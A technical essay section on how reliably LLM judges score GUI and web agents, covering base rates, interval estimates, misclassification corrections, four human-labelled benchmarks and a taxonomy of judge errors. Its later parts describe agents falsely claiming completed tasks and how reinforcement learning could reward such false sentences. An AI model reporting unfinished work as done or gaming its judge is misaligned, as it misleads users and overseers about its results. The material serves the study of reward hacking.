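When the agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, a thousand runs contain 100 successes and 900 failures. The judge accepts 93 of the successes and 261 of the failures, so about three out of four rewards go to failed runs. Agents that are new to hard tasks succeed about this rarely. A developer who had measured a precision of 76% on a balanced test set would badly underestimate the share of rewards that go to failed runs. If the agent later succeeds in 80% of its runs, precision rises to 93% even though the judge has not improved.

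The base rate also makes F1 scores from different test sets hard to compare. The judge with the 45% FPR, which comes from the WebVoyager benchmark, has an F1 of 0.73 on the in-house traces of Rosset and colleagues but only 0.35 on the traces that Browserbase's annotators labelled. The published rates imply that about 57% of the in-house runs were successes, compared with only about 16% of the Browserbase-labelled runs. If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would still have fallen to 0.37, so the base rate accounts for nearly the whole drop. On the second set, its FPR rose from 45% to 60%, while its FNR fell from 24% to 12%.

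FPR depends on the kind of failures in a test set, not on how many there are. The most accurate judge in the study by Sun and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, accepts 11% of the failures in the full set and 30% of those in the hard set.

### How much 300 labelled traces can settle

The lenient judge's FPR of 29% rests on 150 failures. The usual approximate 95% interval is

FPR ± 1.96 × √[FPR × (1 − FPR) / number of failures],

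which here means 7 points either way, or about 22% to 37%. The middle judge's interval runs from 11% to 23%. For the strict judge, with only 3 false positives, the approximation breaks down and gives a lower limit below zero. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative that behaves better near 0% and 100%, runs from 0.7% to 5.7%. So even for the strict judge, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times the measured one.

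Only the failures affect how precisely the FPR can be estimated. If 270 of the 300 traces had been successes, leaving only 30 failures, an FPR near 29% would be uncertain by 16 points either way. Narrowing that to 3 points would take about 880 labelled failures, about 50% more than the 579 in OSReward.

Like the rule of three, these intervals assume independent runs, so repeated attempts at the same task make them too narrow. A common remedy is the cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws whole tasks at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates the FPR. The researcher does this thousands of times and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

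Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in the labels. If the annotators and the judge overlook the same failures, those failures count as true positives, and the measured FPR is too low.

### Correcting an observed success rate

With the judge's error rates in hand, one can estimate how often an agent truly succeeds from how often the judge accepts its runs. Accepted runs are a mixture of correctly accepted successes and wrongly accepted failures:

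observed rate = recall × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

If the lenient judge accepts 55% of an agent's runs, the estimated success rate is (0.55 − 0.293) / (0.933 − 0.293), or 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews it for epidemiologists, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers.

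Lee and colleagues also show that the judge's uncorrected acceptance rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + FNR), and too low when it is above. For their example judge, with an FPR of 30% and a recall of 90%, this threshold is 75%. For the lenient judge, it is 81%, so its acceptance rate would overstate the performance of most agents that still have much room to improve.

The denominator, recall − FPR, is called Youden's J. Collot and colleagues point out that real differences in success rate appear in a judge's acceptance rate multiplied by J. With the lenient judge, whose J is 0.64, a true gain of 10 points appears as 6.4 points. J cannot exceed 1, so acceptance cannot rise faster than true success while the error rates stay fixed. In the SeekJudge experiments, acceptance by CUAJudge rose almost six times as much as the script pass rate. If the scripts were right, the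 judge's error rates must have changed during training.

#### When the correction fails

The correction requires recall to differ from FPR, and in practice recall should be well above it. If the two are equal, the judge accepts successes and failures at the same rate, so its acceptance rate contains no information about the true success rate, and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explicitly assumes that recall is greater than FPR. If recall is only slightly greater, the formula magnifies any error in its inputs.

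The error rates must also be estimated from enough labels. Edwards and colleagues describe a health survey in East Africa in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the figure to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a wide range of values, including zero. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's false positive rate included only 32 people without HIV. A GUI judge's false positive rate is similarly uncertain when its test set contains very few failed attempts.

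Rogan and Gladen's own interval also performs badly because it relies on a normal approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary correct and one imaginary wrong verdict to each group of labelled cases. In their simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, its 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw acceptance rate almost never did.

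The hardest condition to meet in reinforcement learning is that the judge must accept the same share of successes, and the same share of failures, in the runs being measured as in the labelled traces. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid if the proportion of runs that succeed changes. But a policy that learns to exploit the judge changes the share of failures that the judge accepts.

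The two imaginary kettle-shopping policies show how outdated error rates can distort this correction. For both, the judge started with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 20%. For the policy whose judge made only accidental errors, an acceptance rate of 62% gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60%, which is correct. For the policy that learned to take the first blue kettle, an acceptance rate of 90% gives (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 100%, but the policy succeeded in only 20% of its runs. The corrected estimate is further from the true success rate than the raw reward of 90%.

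If the judge had accepted 95% of the runs, the estimate would have been 107%. Edwards and colleagues explain that impossible values like this can arise when the assumed error rates do not apply to the group being studied. An acceptance rate clearly above the judge's measured recall during training is therefore a reason to label new runs immediately.

A judge's error rates can differ a lot between models, even when no model has been trained against it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark answers by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, a biology comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. A judge's error rates could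 differ just as much between two checkpoints of a policy in training. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. Error rates should be shared only if that interval includes zero, and even then sharing them may not be safe.

#### Spending the labels directly

Correcting the judge's success rate requires labeled traces, so an evaluator could skip the correction and label a random sample of the policy's runs instead. Suppose the policy truly succeeds 40% of the time, the judge is the lenient one, and the budget covers 300 labels. Using the labels to measure the judge's error rates on 150 successes and 150 failures gives a corrected success rate accurate to about ±7 percentage points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Estimating the success rate directly from 300 labeled random runs is accurate to about ±5.5 points.

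Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge's recall and fail recall (1 − FPR) are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the correction can beat direct labelling at any true rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference also combines the two sources, by taking the judge's acceptance rate over all runs and adding the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict in the labelled sample. If the judge accepts 55% of all runs and people accept 15 percentage points fewer than the judge in the sample, the estimate is 40%. With the same 300 labels, the estimate is accurate to just under 5 points. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of the method worked well in cases where the correction with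 shared error rates did not.

The labelled sample has to come from the policy being measured, so each new checkpoint needs new labels. This requires more labelling than the Rogan-Gladen correction, whose main advantage is that it can reuse old error rates. But the new labels are useful in themselves to a developer who suspects reward hacking, because the new sample would include any trick the policy has learned since the last check.

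### What a report should include

Researchers should report at least the full confusion matrix, because its four counts are enough to calculate every measure in this section, as well as the base rate of the test set. But many researchers choose their traces to get a balanced set, as in *CUARewardBench*. In that case, they should also estimate how often the policy succeeds in training, so that readers can calculate the precision of the actual rewards.

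Readers also need to know which agent and checkpoint produced the traces, on what tasks, and how the researchers selected them. The error rates need uncertainty intervals that account for repeated attempts at the same task.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, does most of this in a short appendix. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar, and gives the judge's confusion matrix on 164 labelled pairs. It corrects the judge's rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula and resamples whole papers to get its intervals. It also states that none of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the judge's error rates for those comparisons are an untested assumption.

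ByteDance reported an F1 of 83.8 on 300 traces. If it had also reported the number of successes and the false positive rate, readers could have calculated the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

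## How often do judges err on traces labelled by people?

In four sets of GUI agent traces labelled by people, excluding one subset chosen for its difficulty, judges wrongly accepted between 1% and 60% of failed runs. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate of 27 models in the largest comparison, wrongly accepted 11%. The spread is partly due to the judges, but much of it is due to the kinds of failure in each set and what the annotators counted as success.

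### AgentRewardBench: 1,302 web traces

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025) contains traces from four language models working on 351 web tasks. The tasks came from five existing benchmarks, including WebArena, and ranged from shopping to updating records in business software. Six web-agent researchers read the traces and could open the environment when the screenshots were not enough. For each trace, they recorded whether the agent had achieved the goal, whether it had done anything that could cause unintended side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop. They settled disagreements by discussion.

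A second annotator labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. Experts counted about 42% of those runs as successes, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore about 0.78, which is high for this kind of task, but it covers only one agent on one benchmark.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges and ranked them by precision. The best was GPT-4o, given the agent's reasoning and a text version of the final page, with a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. About three in ten of the runs it accepted had therefore failed. Lù and colleagues concluded that judges needed to become more precise before they would be useful for evaluation or training. Precision also varied widely between benchmarks. An older judge, AER-C, had a precision of 100% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, but 56% on VisualWebArena,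 where the agent has to reason about images.

The FPR looks much better than the precision because most of the runs failed. Rosset and colleagues counted 356 successes and 946 failures in the set. If the test portion has the same mix, GPT-4o accepted about 128 of every 946 failures, an FPR of about 14%.

That figure probably makes the judge look better than it is. In 663 of the 946 failures, the agent ran out of steps before finishing. Such a run often breaks off mid-task without claiming success, so it should be fairly easy to reject. If all 128 false positives came from the other 283 failures, in which the agent stopped by itself, the FPR on those would be 45%. The true figure lies between 14% and 45%. These failures matter most for reward hacking, because a failed run has to end convincingly to be rewarded.

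### CUARewardBench: 272 desktop traces

*CUARewardBench*, from October 2025, covers desktop software instead of websites. The Youtu-Agent Team took existing traces of seven agents on OSWorld tasks, in programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP and Chrome. The team left out tasks that no agent had solved and tasks that nearly all had solved, and kept only traces with fewer than 25 steps. The resulting set has 139 successes and 133 failures.

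The team had people label the traces to get more reliable labels than OSWorld's scripts provide. A run counted as a success only if the final state matched the instruction and the agent left no unrequested change that somebody would have to undo. Harmless extra clicks did not count against the run.

The team mainly tested open models that a laboratory could afford to run during training. It used two prompts from earlier projects. Under the ZeroGUI prompt, the judge must describe each screenshot and then decide whether the task succeeded. The judge must instead check the run step by step under the SE-WSM prompt, and look for redundant steps and the first mistake.

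| Judge | Prompt | FPR | FNR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | ZeroGUI | 29% | 7% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5V | SE-WSM | 17% | 23% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SE-WSM | 21% | 26% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ZeroGUI | 51% | 25% | 61% |
| SE-WSM-7B | SE-WSM | 9% | 80% | 70% |

GLM-4.5V had the highest accuracy of any single model, but its error rates depended heavily on the prompt. The stricter prompt cut its FPR from 29% to 17% and tripled its FNR. An error rate reported for GLM-4.5V is therefore incomplete without the prompt.

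SE-WSM-7B, a small model trained specially to judge GUI agents, has the lowest FPR in the table but is the least useful judge. It accepted only 40 of the 272 runs, and 12 of those had failed. A low FPR is useful only if the judge also accepts a reasonable share of the successful runs. SE-WSM-7B's developers trained it on 860 traces from 43 Chrome tasks, so it had little training on the other programs.

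### CUAVerifierBench: 246 traces from one small agent

Rosset and colleagues published CUAVerifierBench in April 2026, mainly to compare their Universal Verifier with two older judges. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its actions. WebJudge picks out the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the actions. All the benchmark's traces come from Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, on tasks from WebTailBench, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled the other 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web.

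The table gives the error rates for whether the task was done. The labelling rule was whether a reasonable user would consider it done.

| Judge and model | In-house FPR | FNR | F1 | Kappa | Browserbase FPR | FNR | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
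| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made the WebVoyager judge stricter. On the in-house traces, its FPR fell from 0.45 to 0.10, while its FNR rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Its kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.43, and the improvement was larger still on the Browserbase traces. WebJudge also became stricter, but it gained much less from the change. On the in-house traces, its FPR fell by 15 points, its FNR rose by 24, and its kappa dropped.

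The Universal Verifier has by far the lowest FPR on both sets. Its 0.08 on the Browserbase traces is a better estimate of how it would do elsewhere than its 0.01 on the in-house traces. The published rates imply that the in-house set contains only 59 failures, and even a judge that accepted none of them could have a true FPR of about 5%, by the rule of three. Rosset and colleagues also used this set to measure progress while developing the verifier, and both the labels and the verifier's prompts follow their guidelines on what counts as success, which the older judges did not have.

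#### Do people agree with each other any better?

On 103 Browserbase runs with two annotators, the two agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time before they saw the verifier's verdict and 82.5% of the time afterwards. But their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53, because they accepted fewer runs the second time, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63%.

Rosset and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Its kappa of 0.58 is slightly above this human range of 0.53 to 0.57, but it comes from labels that the annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict. Against their earlier, independent labels, its kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. The verifier also benefits from being compared with the combined label of several people, which is less noisy than any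 one person's label.

Most of the annotators' changes probably corrected real oversights, in which case 0.39 is too low. The choice of labels barely affects the FPR, which was 0.05 against the independent labels and 0.04 against the later ones, but the FNR falls from 0.62 to 0.35 when the later labels are used. The verifier's results are therefore more reliable for people mainly worried about failures being rewarded than for people worried about successes being rejected.

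### OSReward: 1,019 traces and 27 judges

The most careful labels come from Sun and colleagues (July 2026). Their annotators wrote tasks for live websites, an Android phone, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks, sometimes taking as many as 100 steps. An automatic filter removed runs that the environment had spoiled, for example because a website kept blocking the agent. This left 1,128 traces.

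Three annotators from a pool of six labelled each trace independently and had to write down their reasons. All six were computer science graduate students who had first tried out the software. All three annotators agreed on 75% of the traces, and two senior reviewers discussed each of the remaining 282 until they reached a verdict. The reviewers also discarded 109 traces with quality problems. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

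Any two annotators agreed on 83.3% of the traces on average. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" value of 0.797 for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. In its ordinary form, alpha is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

With two possible verdicts, chance disagreement cannot be much more than 50%, so an observed disagreement of 16.7% gives an alpha of at most about 0.67. The published value of 0.797 is higher than that, so it should not be compared with ordinary kappas from other sets.

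When three people split on a run that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so the 282 splits imply that individual annotators were wrong at least 8% of the time. The final labels should be much more accurate, but senior reviewers still found 18 wrong ones among the 373 traces they re-examined as candidates for a harder subset. The other 646 traces, most of them presumably easier, did not get this extra check.

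#### Strong, strict and lenient judges

All 27 models received the same prompt, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, at 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both at 89.5%. That gap is about two of the 1,019 traces, and the sampling error is about two percentage points, so no model is clearly the most accurate. The least accurate model scored 69.4%.

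The table shows recall on the successes and fail recall (100% minus the FPR) for four of the models.

| Judge | Success recall, all traces | Fail recall, all traces | Success recall, hard traces | Fail recall, hard traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (strong) | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (strict) | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o (lenient) | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
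| Qwen3-VL-30B (very lenient) | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 rejected more of the failures than any other model, including the more accurate ones, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the successes. The same model made the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge stricter in the tests by Rosset and colleagues. Some of the apparent effect of using a stronger model in those tests probably came from GPT-5.2's particular strictness.

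Sun and colleagues describe 90% accuracy as a common working standard for a reward model. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent succeeds. With Claude Opus 4.8's error rates as a judge, an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs would get slightly more than half of its rewards for failed runs.

A judge's verdicts on individual traces are also less stable than its overall accuracy. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judges several times on the same traces, with some randomness in the judges' output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed while accuracy stayed nearly constant. The changes cancel out in a benchmark score, but in training each verdict becomes the reward for a particular trace.

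#### The hard traces

The hard subset contains 284 traces, 86 successes and 198 failures, and the annotators had disagreed on most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 60 of the successes and 60 of the failures, so it was no more accurate than a program that always answers "fail".

Other models did worse on the hard traces than on the full set. GPT-5 judged about 87% of the successes and 88% of the failures correctly on the full set. On the hard traces, it accepted 43% of the successes and 35% of the failures, which is close to guessing. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 195 of the 198 failures.

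These results look less alarming given that Sun and colleagues selected runs that people found hard to judge and deliberately included a higher share of failures than the full set has. Claude Opus 4.8 judged about 97% of the 735 traces outside the hard subset correctly. The hard subset makes up 28% of the traces but accounts for about four-fifths of the model's errors. The overall accuracy of 90% therefore depends largely on how many contentious runs the set includes, and it would have been considerably higher with half as many.

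The hard traces may be more relevant to reward hacking, though, because training moves an agent towards whatever failures its judge accepts. Those failures are much more common among the hard traces than the easy ones.

### Can cheaper labels replace people?

Labelling by hand is slow (roughly 800 hours for OSReward), so researchers often test judges against labels that take less work, such as the results of script checks where a benchmark has them. Lù and colleagues compared the scripts of their five benchmarks with the experts' labels and found a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. The scripts rejected 44% of the successes but accepted only about 4% of the failures, by the same estimate as for GPT-4o.

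Many of these rejections have trivial causes. In one WebArena task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the script rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name.

The errors would matter less if they affected all agents equally, but they do not. On WebArena, the three ways of measuring success gave these results:

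| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts' labels gave GPT-4o a success rate nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's, but both the judge and the scripts gave it a lower one. The percentages imply 78 runs for each of these two agents, so GPT-4o trailed by only two runs under the judge and three under the scripts. Still, the judge overestimated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and the other agents' by only 5 to 9. A developer who used the judge to compare two agents could easily have picked the wrong one.

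Overly strict scripts also make judges look too lenient. If a script wrongly rejects a successful run and the judge accepts it, the comparison counts a false positive against the judge. This makes it hard to interpret another test by Sun and colleagues, which compared judges with the scripts of three benchmarks. Agreement was close to 90% at best on phone tasks, about six points lower on web tasks, and well below that on the desktop tasks of OSWorld. In 88% of the disagreements on OSWorld, the judge had accepted a run that the script rejected.

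Sun and colleagues attribute the judges' poor agreement with scripts on desktop tasks to the leniency they had already measured against human labels. This is plausible because the errors go in the same direction, but scripts that are too strict would produce the same pattern. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the agreement rate. Separating the two explanations would require people to relabel the runs on which judge and script disagree. This would be far less work than labelling every run, although it would miss the runs that judge and script both get wrong.

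#### Labels from other judges

A developer can also use a better judge's verdicts as labels. Rosset and colleagues did this with the Universal Verifier on nearly 3,000 runs from three web benchmarks. On the WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge accepted 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while the Universal Verifier accepted 37.9%. If the verifier's verdicts are treated as correct, the benchmark's judge had an FPR of 60% on Fara-7B's runs and 72% on those of an agent based on GPT-5.

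However, the verifier rejects about three in ten real successes, and this comparison counts each of them as a failure. If its error rates on the Browserbase traces also apply here, about a quarter of the Fara-7B runs it rejected were successes. The older judge was certainly too lenient, but probably slightly less so than it appears here.

Labelling traces by agreement among several judges takes even less effort. To train their own reward models, Sun and colleagues kept only traces on which several strong judges gave nearly unanimous verdicts, about 85% of the traces judged. This is a sensible way to collect training data, but it measures errors poorly because it removes the contentious traces, where most of the errors are, and keeps any trace that all of the judges get wrong in the same way. Such shared errors are a real problem because the best judges tend to fail on the same runs. Their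 verdicts agree at a kappa of about 0.71.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked together

GPT-4o served as a judge in three of the four studies, so comparing those three shows how much its error rates depend on the test.

| Traces | What GPT-4o received | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | The agent's reasoning and the final page as text | about 14% | 17% |
| CUAVerifierBench, in-house | Screenshots and the final answer | 45% | 24% |
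| CUAVerifierBench, Browserbase | Screenshots and the final answer | 60% | 12% |
| OSReward, all traces | The last five screenshots, reasoning and actions | 31% | 3% |
| OSReward, hard traces | The last five screenshots, reasoning and actions | 83% | 9% |

The different inputs and prompts explain some of this variation, but not all of it. The WebVoyager judge was the same on both parts of CUAVerifierBench, and so was the judge on both parts of OSReward. Between the two parts of each, only the runs, the tasks and the labellers changed.

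Precision is even less comparable across benchmarks because it also depends on the base rate of successful runs. GLM-4.5V reached 83% on *CUARewardBench*, and GPT-4o reached 70% on AgentRewardBench, where only about a quarter of the runs are successes. GLM-4.5V's precision would be about 64% if its benchmark had that same share of successes and its error rates stayed the same.

#### Different rules for success

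The annotators also followed different rules, so a judge that accepts a run can be right in one set and wrong in another. Suppose an agent puts the cheapest blue kettle in the basket, as asked, but also adds an unwanted extended warranty. Lù and colleagues treat side effects as a separate question, so the run can still be a success. Sun and colleagues would also count it as a success and record the warranty in a separate rating of how well the agent kept to the user's intent. Rosset and colleagues would count the run as a failure. *CUARewardBench* would too, because somebody would have to remove the warranty.

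Purchases raise a similar problem. In one AgentRewardBench task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, and Lù and colleagues treat this as a failure because it never bought anything. When Rosset and colleagues asked an agent to buy a face wash on Amazon, their criteria required it to reach the point of payment but go no further. They consider stopping there correct unless the user has clearly given the agent permission to pay. Both rules are reasonable, but a judge that has learned one will make systematic errors under the other.

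Different labelling rules can change a judge's measured error rates even when its verdicts stay the same. An expert who checked 30 AgentRewardBench successes for Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of them, or 27% (95% interval about 14% to 44%). If the same share of all the successes in the set would fail under the expert's rules, and GPT-4o accepted those runs as often as the other successes, its precision would drop from 70% to about 51% and its FPR would rise from 14% to about 20%.

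In CUAVerifierBench, annotators gave every trace two labels. The first records whether the user got what they wanted, and the second whether the agent did its part well, even if something outside its control, such as a login page, then stopped it. The verdicts of the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o on the in-house traces have an FPR of 45% and a kappa of 0.31 against the first label. The same verdicts have an FPR of 52% and a kappa of 0.17 against the second.

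## Which runs do judges get wrong, and why?

Judges most often misjudge runs in which the agent stops short of the goal but reports success. They rely heavily on the agent's written record, which is the evidence a policy can most easily change. But judges are lenient even without the agent's commentary, so the agent's persuasive writing only partly explains these errors.

### Six kinds of error

Sun and colleagues sorted judges' wrong verdicts on OSReward into six kinds. A strong vision-language model labeled each wrong verdict, and people checked every label. The table illustrates the six kinds with the kettle task.

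| Kind of error | What happens | In the kettle task |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: task incomplete | The run stops short of the goal, and the agent usually claims to have finished. | The agent opens the right kettle's page but never presses the basket button. |
| False positive: wrong action | The agent acts on the wrong thing, but the record looks plausible. | A dearer blue kettle is in the basket. |
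| False positive: error suppressed | Something goes wrong midway and leaves no trace in the last screens or the closing text. | The shop switches the colour to black, and the later screens don't show the colour. |
| False negative: strict on path | The agent reaches the goal by a route the judge did not expect. | The agent goes straight to the product's web address without searching. |
| False negative: strict on deviation | The judge mistakes detours for failure. | The agent opens two wrong pages first. |
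| False negative: ambiguous completion | The final screen does not visibly confirm success. | A pop-up covers the basket. |

In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. False positives outnumbered false negatives three to one, so the other two kinds of false positive together made up less than a tenth of the errors. For the strongest judges, the ratio of false positives to false negatives was about two to one.

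These ratios probably describe the seven representative judges whose errors Sun and colleagues plot. The published recall figures for all 27 judges imply that the average judge accepted 23% of the failures and rejected 7% of the successes. On this set, that amounts to more than four false positives for each false negative.

Sun and colleagues also say that accepting incomplete tasks is every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. Their own figures show this cannot be true of GPT-5.2, the strictest judge, which wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures. Judges are usually too lenient, but a developer who picks a strict one will mostly see successes wrongly rejected.

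### Failures that read like successes

One OSReward task required the agent to run the command `git status`. The agent wrote as if it had done this, but neither the command nor its output appears in the terminal. In another run, the agent repeatedly failed to insert an image into a LibreCAD drawing and then saved the file. The successful save made the drawing look finished, although it was visibly wrong. In a third run, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, although the formula returned zero and the source data on screen were nonzero.

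Judges sometimes accept runs in which the agent has done nearly all of the task. In an example from *CUARewardBench*, the agent had to strike through a line of text and missed the last few characters. The judge overlooked the mistake and accepted the run.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) describes a real trace that closely resembles the imagined kettle habit. The task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product, clicked the first result and put it in the cart. The judge accepted the run, even though the agent did not sort or filter the results and never checked out.

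Judges may accept failed runs partly because a yes-or-no verdict has no option for a half-finished task. Andrade and colleagues normally let their judges answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", and counted only "success" as acceptance. When they allowed only "success" or "failure", the false positive rate rose from 53% to 64% on web tasks from the VisualWebArena benchmark. It rose by only two percentage points on OSWorld's desktop tasks, so the format explains at most a small part of the leniency there.

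### Unsupported answers

When a task asks for information, the agent can finish every visible step and still give an answer it never checked. One OSReward agent recommended a documentary as recently popular, although the page showed it was from 2017 and nothing in the trace supported the claim. Andrade and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which the judge approved an answer that nothing in the trace could have supported.

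Small misquotations are harder to catch because the agent visited the right page. Rosset and colleagues asked an agent to look up the performance of an image-captioning model. The agent opened the paper's abstract, which gives an improvement of 2.8% on a standard captioning score, but reported 6.2%. Their Universal Verifier caught the error, but a judge that checks only whether the agent found a suitable source and gave a plausible number would accept the run.

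### Unrequested side effects

An agent can also do what the user asked and then do something the user didn't ask for. In a run described by Rosset and colleagues, the user wanted to compare the shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent also added the sensor to the cart. A judge that checks only whether the comparison is correct can miss this extra action.

Judges often miss side effects even when the prompt asks about them. Human annotators found minor out-of-scope actions in 59 of 439 successful OSReward runs. Sun and colleagues had judges rate the same runs, then averaged each judge's accuracy across the rating levels, so a judge that gave every run the same rating would score 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 58.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.9%, as judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done.

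### Evidence outside the last screenshots

Many judges see only the end of a run and can miss decisive evidence that appeared much earlier. Rosset and colleagues asked an agent to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and then buy it on Amazon. In a run with 14 screenshots, the tenth was the most relevant to the magazine's recommendation, and the last had the best evidence about the purchase. A judge given only the last three screenshots would see a face wash on Amazon but would have to rely on the agent's claim that it was the recommended one. It would need at least the last five to see both pieces of evidence.

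Sun and colleagues found that giving judges more screenshots had little benefit on OSReward. When they varied the number of final screenshots from one to 16, each judge's accuracy moved by two or three points without any trend. The judges always had the full text history, so they could read what the agent said it had found on earlier pages. That may explain why the missing images mattered so little, but it also means the judges accepted the agent's text in place of the evidence.

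### What changes a verdict

Sun and colleagues tested this dependence in 12 judges by changing one part of the input at a time and comparing the new verdicts with the originals.

| Change | Effect on average accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and action text | Falls by 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | Falls by 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Change the selection of screenshots, or remove the red mark that shows where the agent clicked | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
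| Rerun a judge on the same input with some randomness | Nearly constant | 6–9% |

The last row, which comes from a smaller group of judges, shows how often verdicts flip when the input stays the same. Changing the screenshots flips no more verdicts than this, so the effect may be mostly noise. Removing the text flips far more. The resulting loss of accuracy was several times larger on web tasks, where the agent's goal is often clear from the words it typed but not from the last screenshots.

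The text misleads the judge more often than the accuracy figures show. Removing all the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts, so about 15% went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Removing only the agent's reasoning changed about 7% from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are noise, but they suggest that most of the useful information is in the record of actions, and that the reasoning misleads the judge almost as often as it helps.

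The judges evidently accepted false successes despite a warning in the prompt that the history might contain false claims of success and that the listed actions might not have taken effect. Removing the reasoning does not remove every claim of success. On Ubuntu, for example, the agent ends a run with an action called "done", which signals that the task is complete.

#### Why reliance on the agent's account is exploitable

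The agent writes the text itself, but the software produces the screenshots. The agent can write that the cheapest blue kettle is in the basket without having found it, but the basket page will show that kettle only if the agent has found it.

Suppose two of the eight attempts at the kettle task choose the first blue kettle on the page, which is too expensive. One ends with "Added a blue kettle to the basket", and the judge rejects it. The other ends with "I compared the prices and confirmed that this is the cheapest", and the judge accepts it. GRPO then makes the whole second attempt more likely, including the false sentence. If the sentence also gets failed attempts accepted on other tasks, the policy can learn to use it generally.

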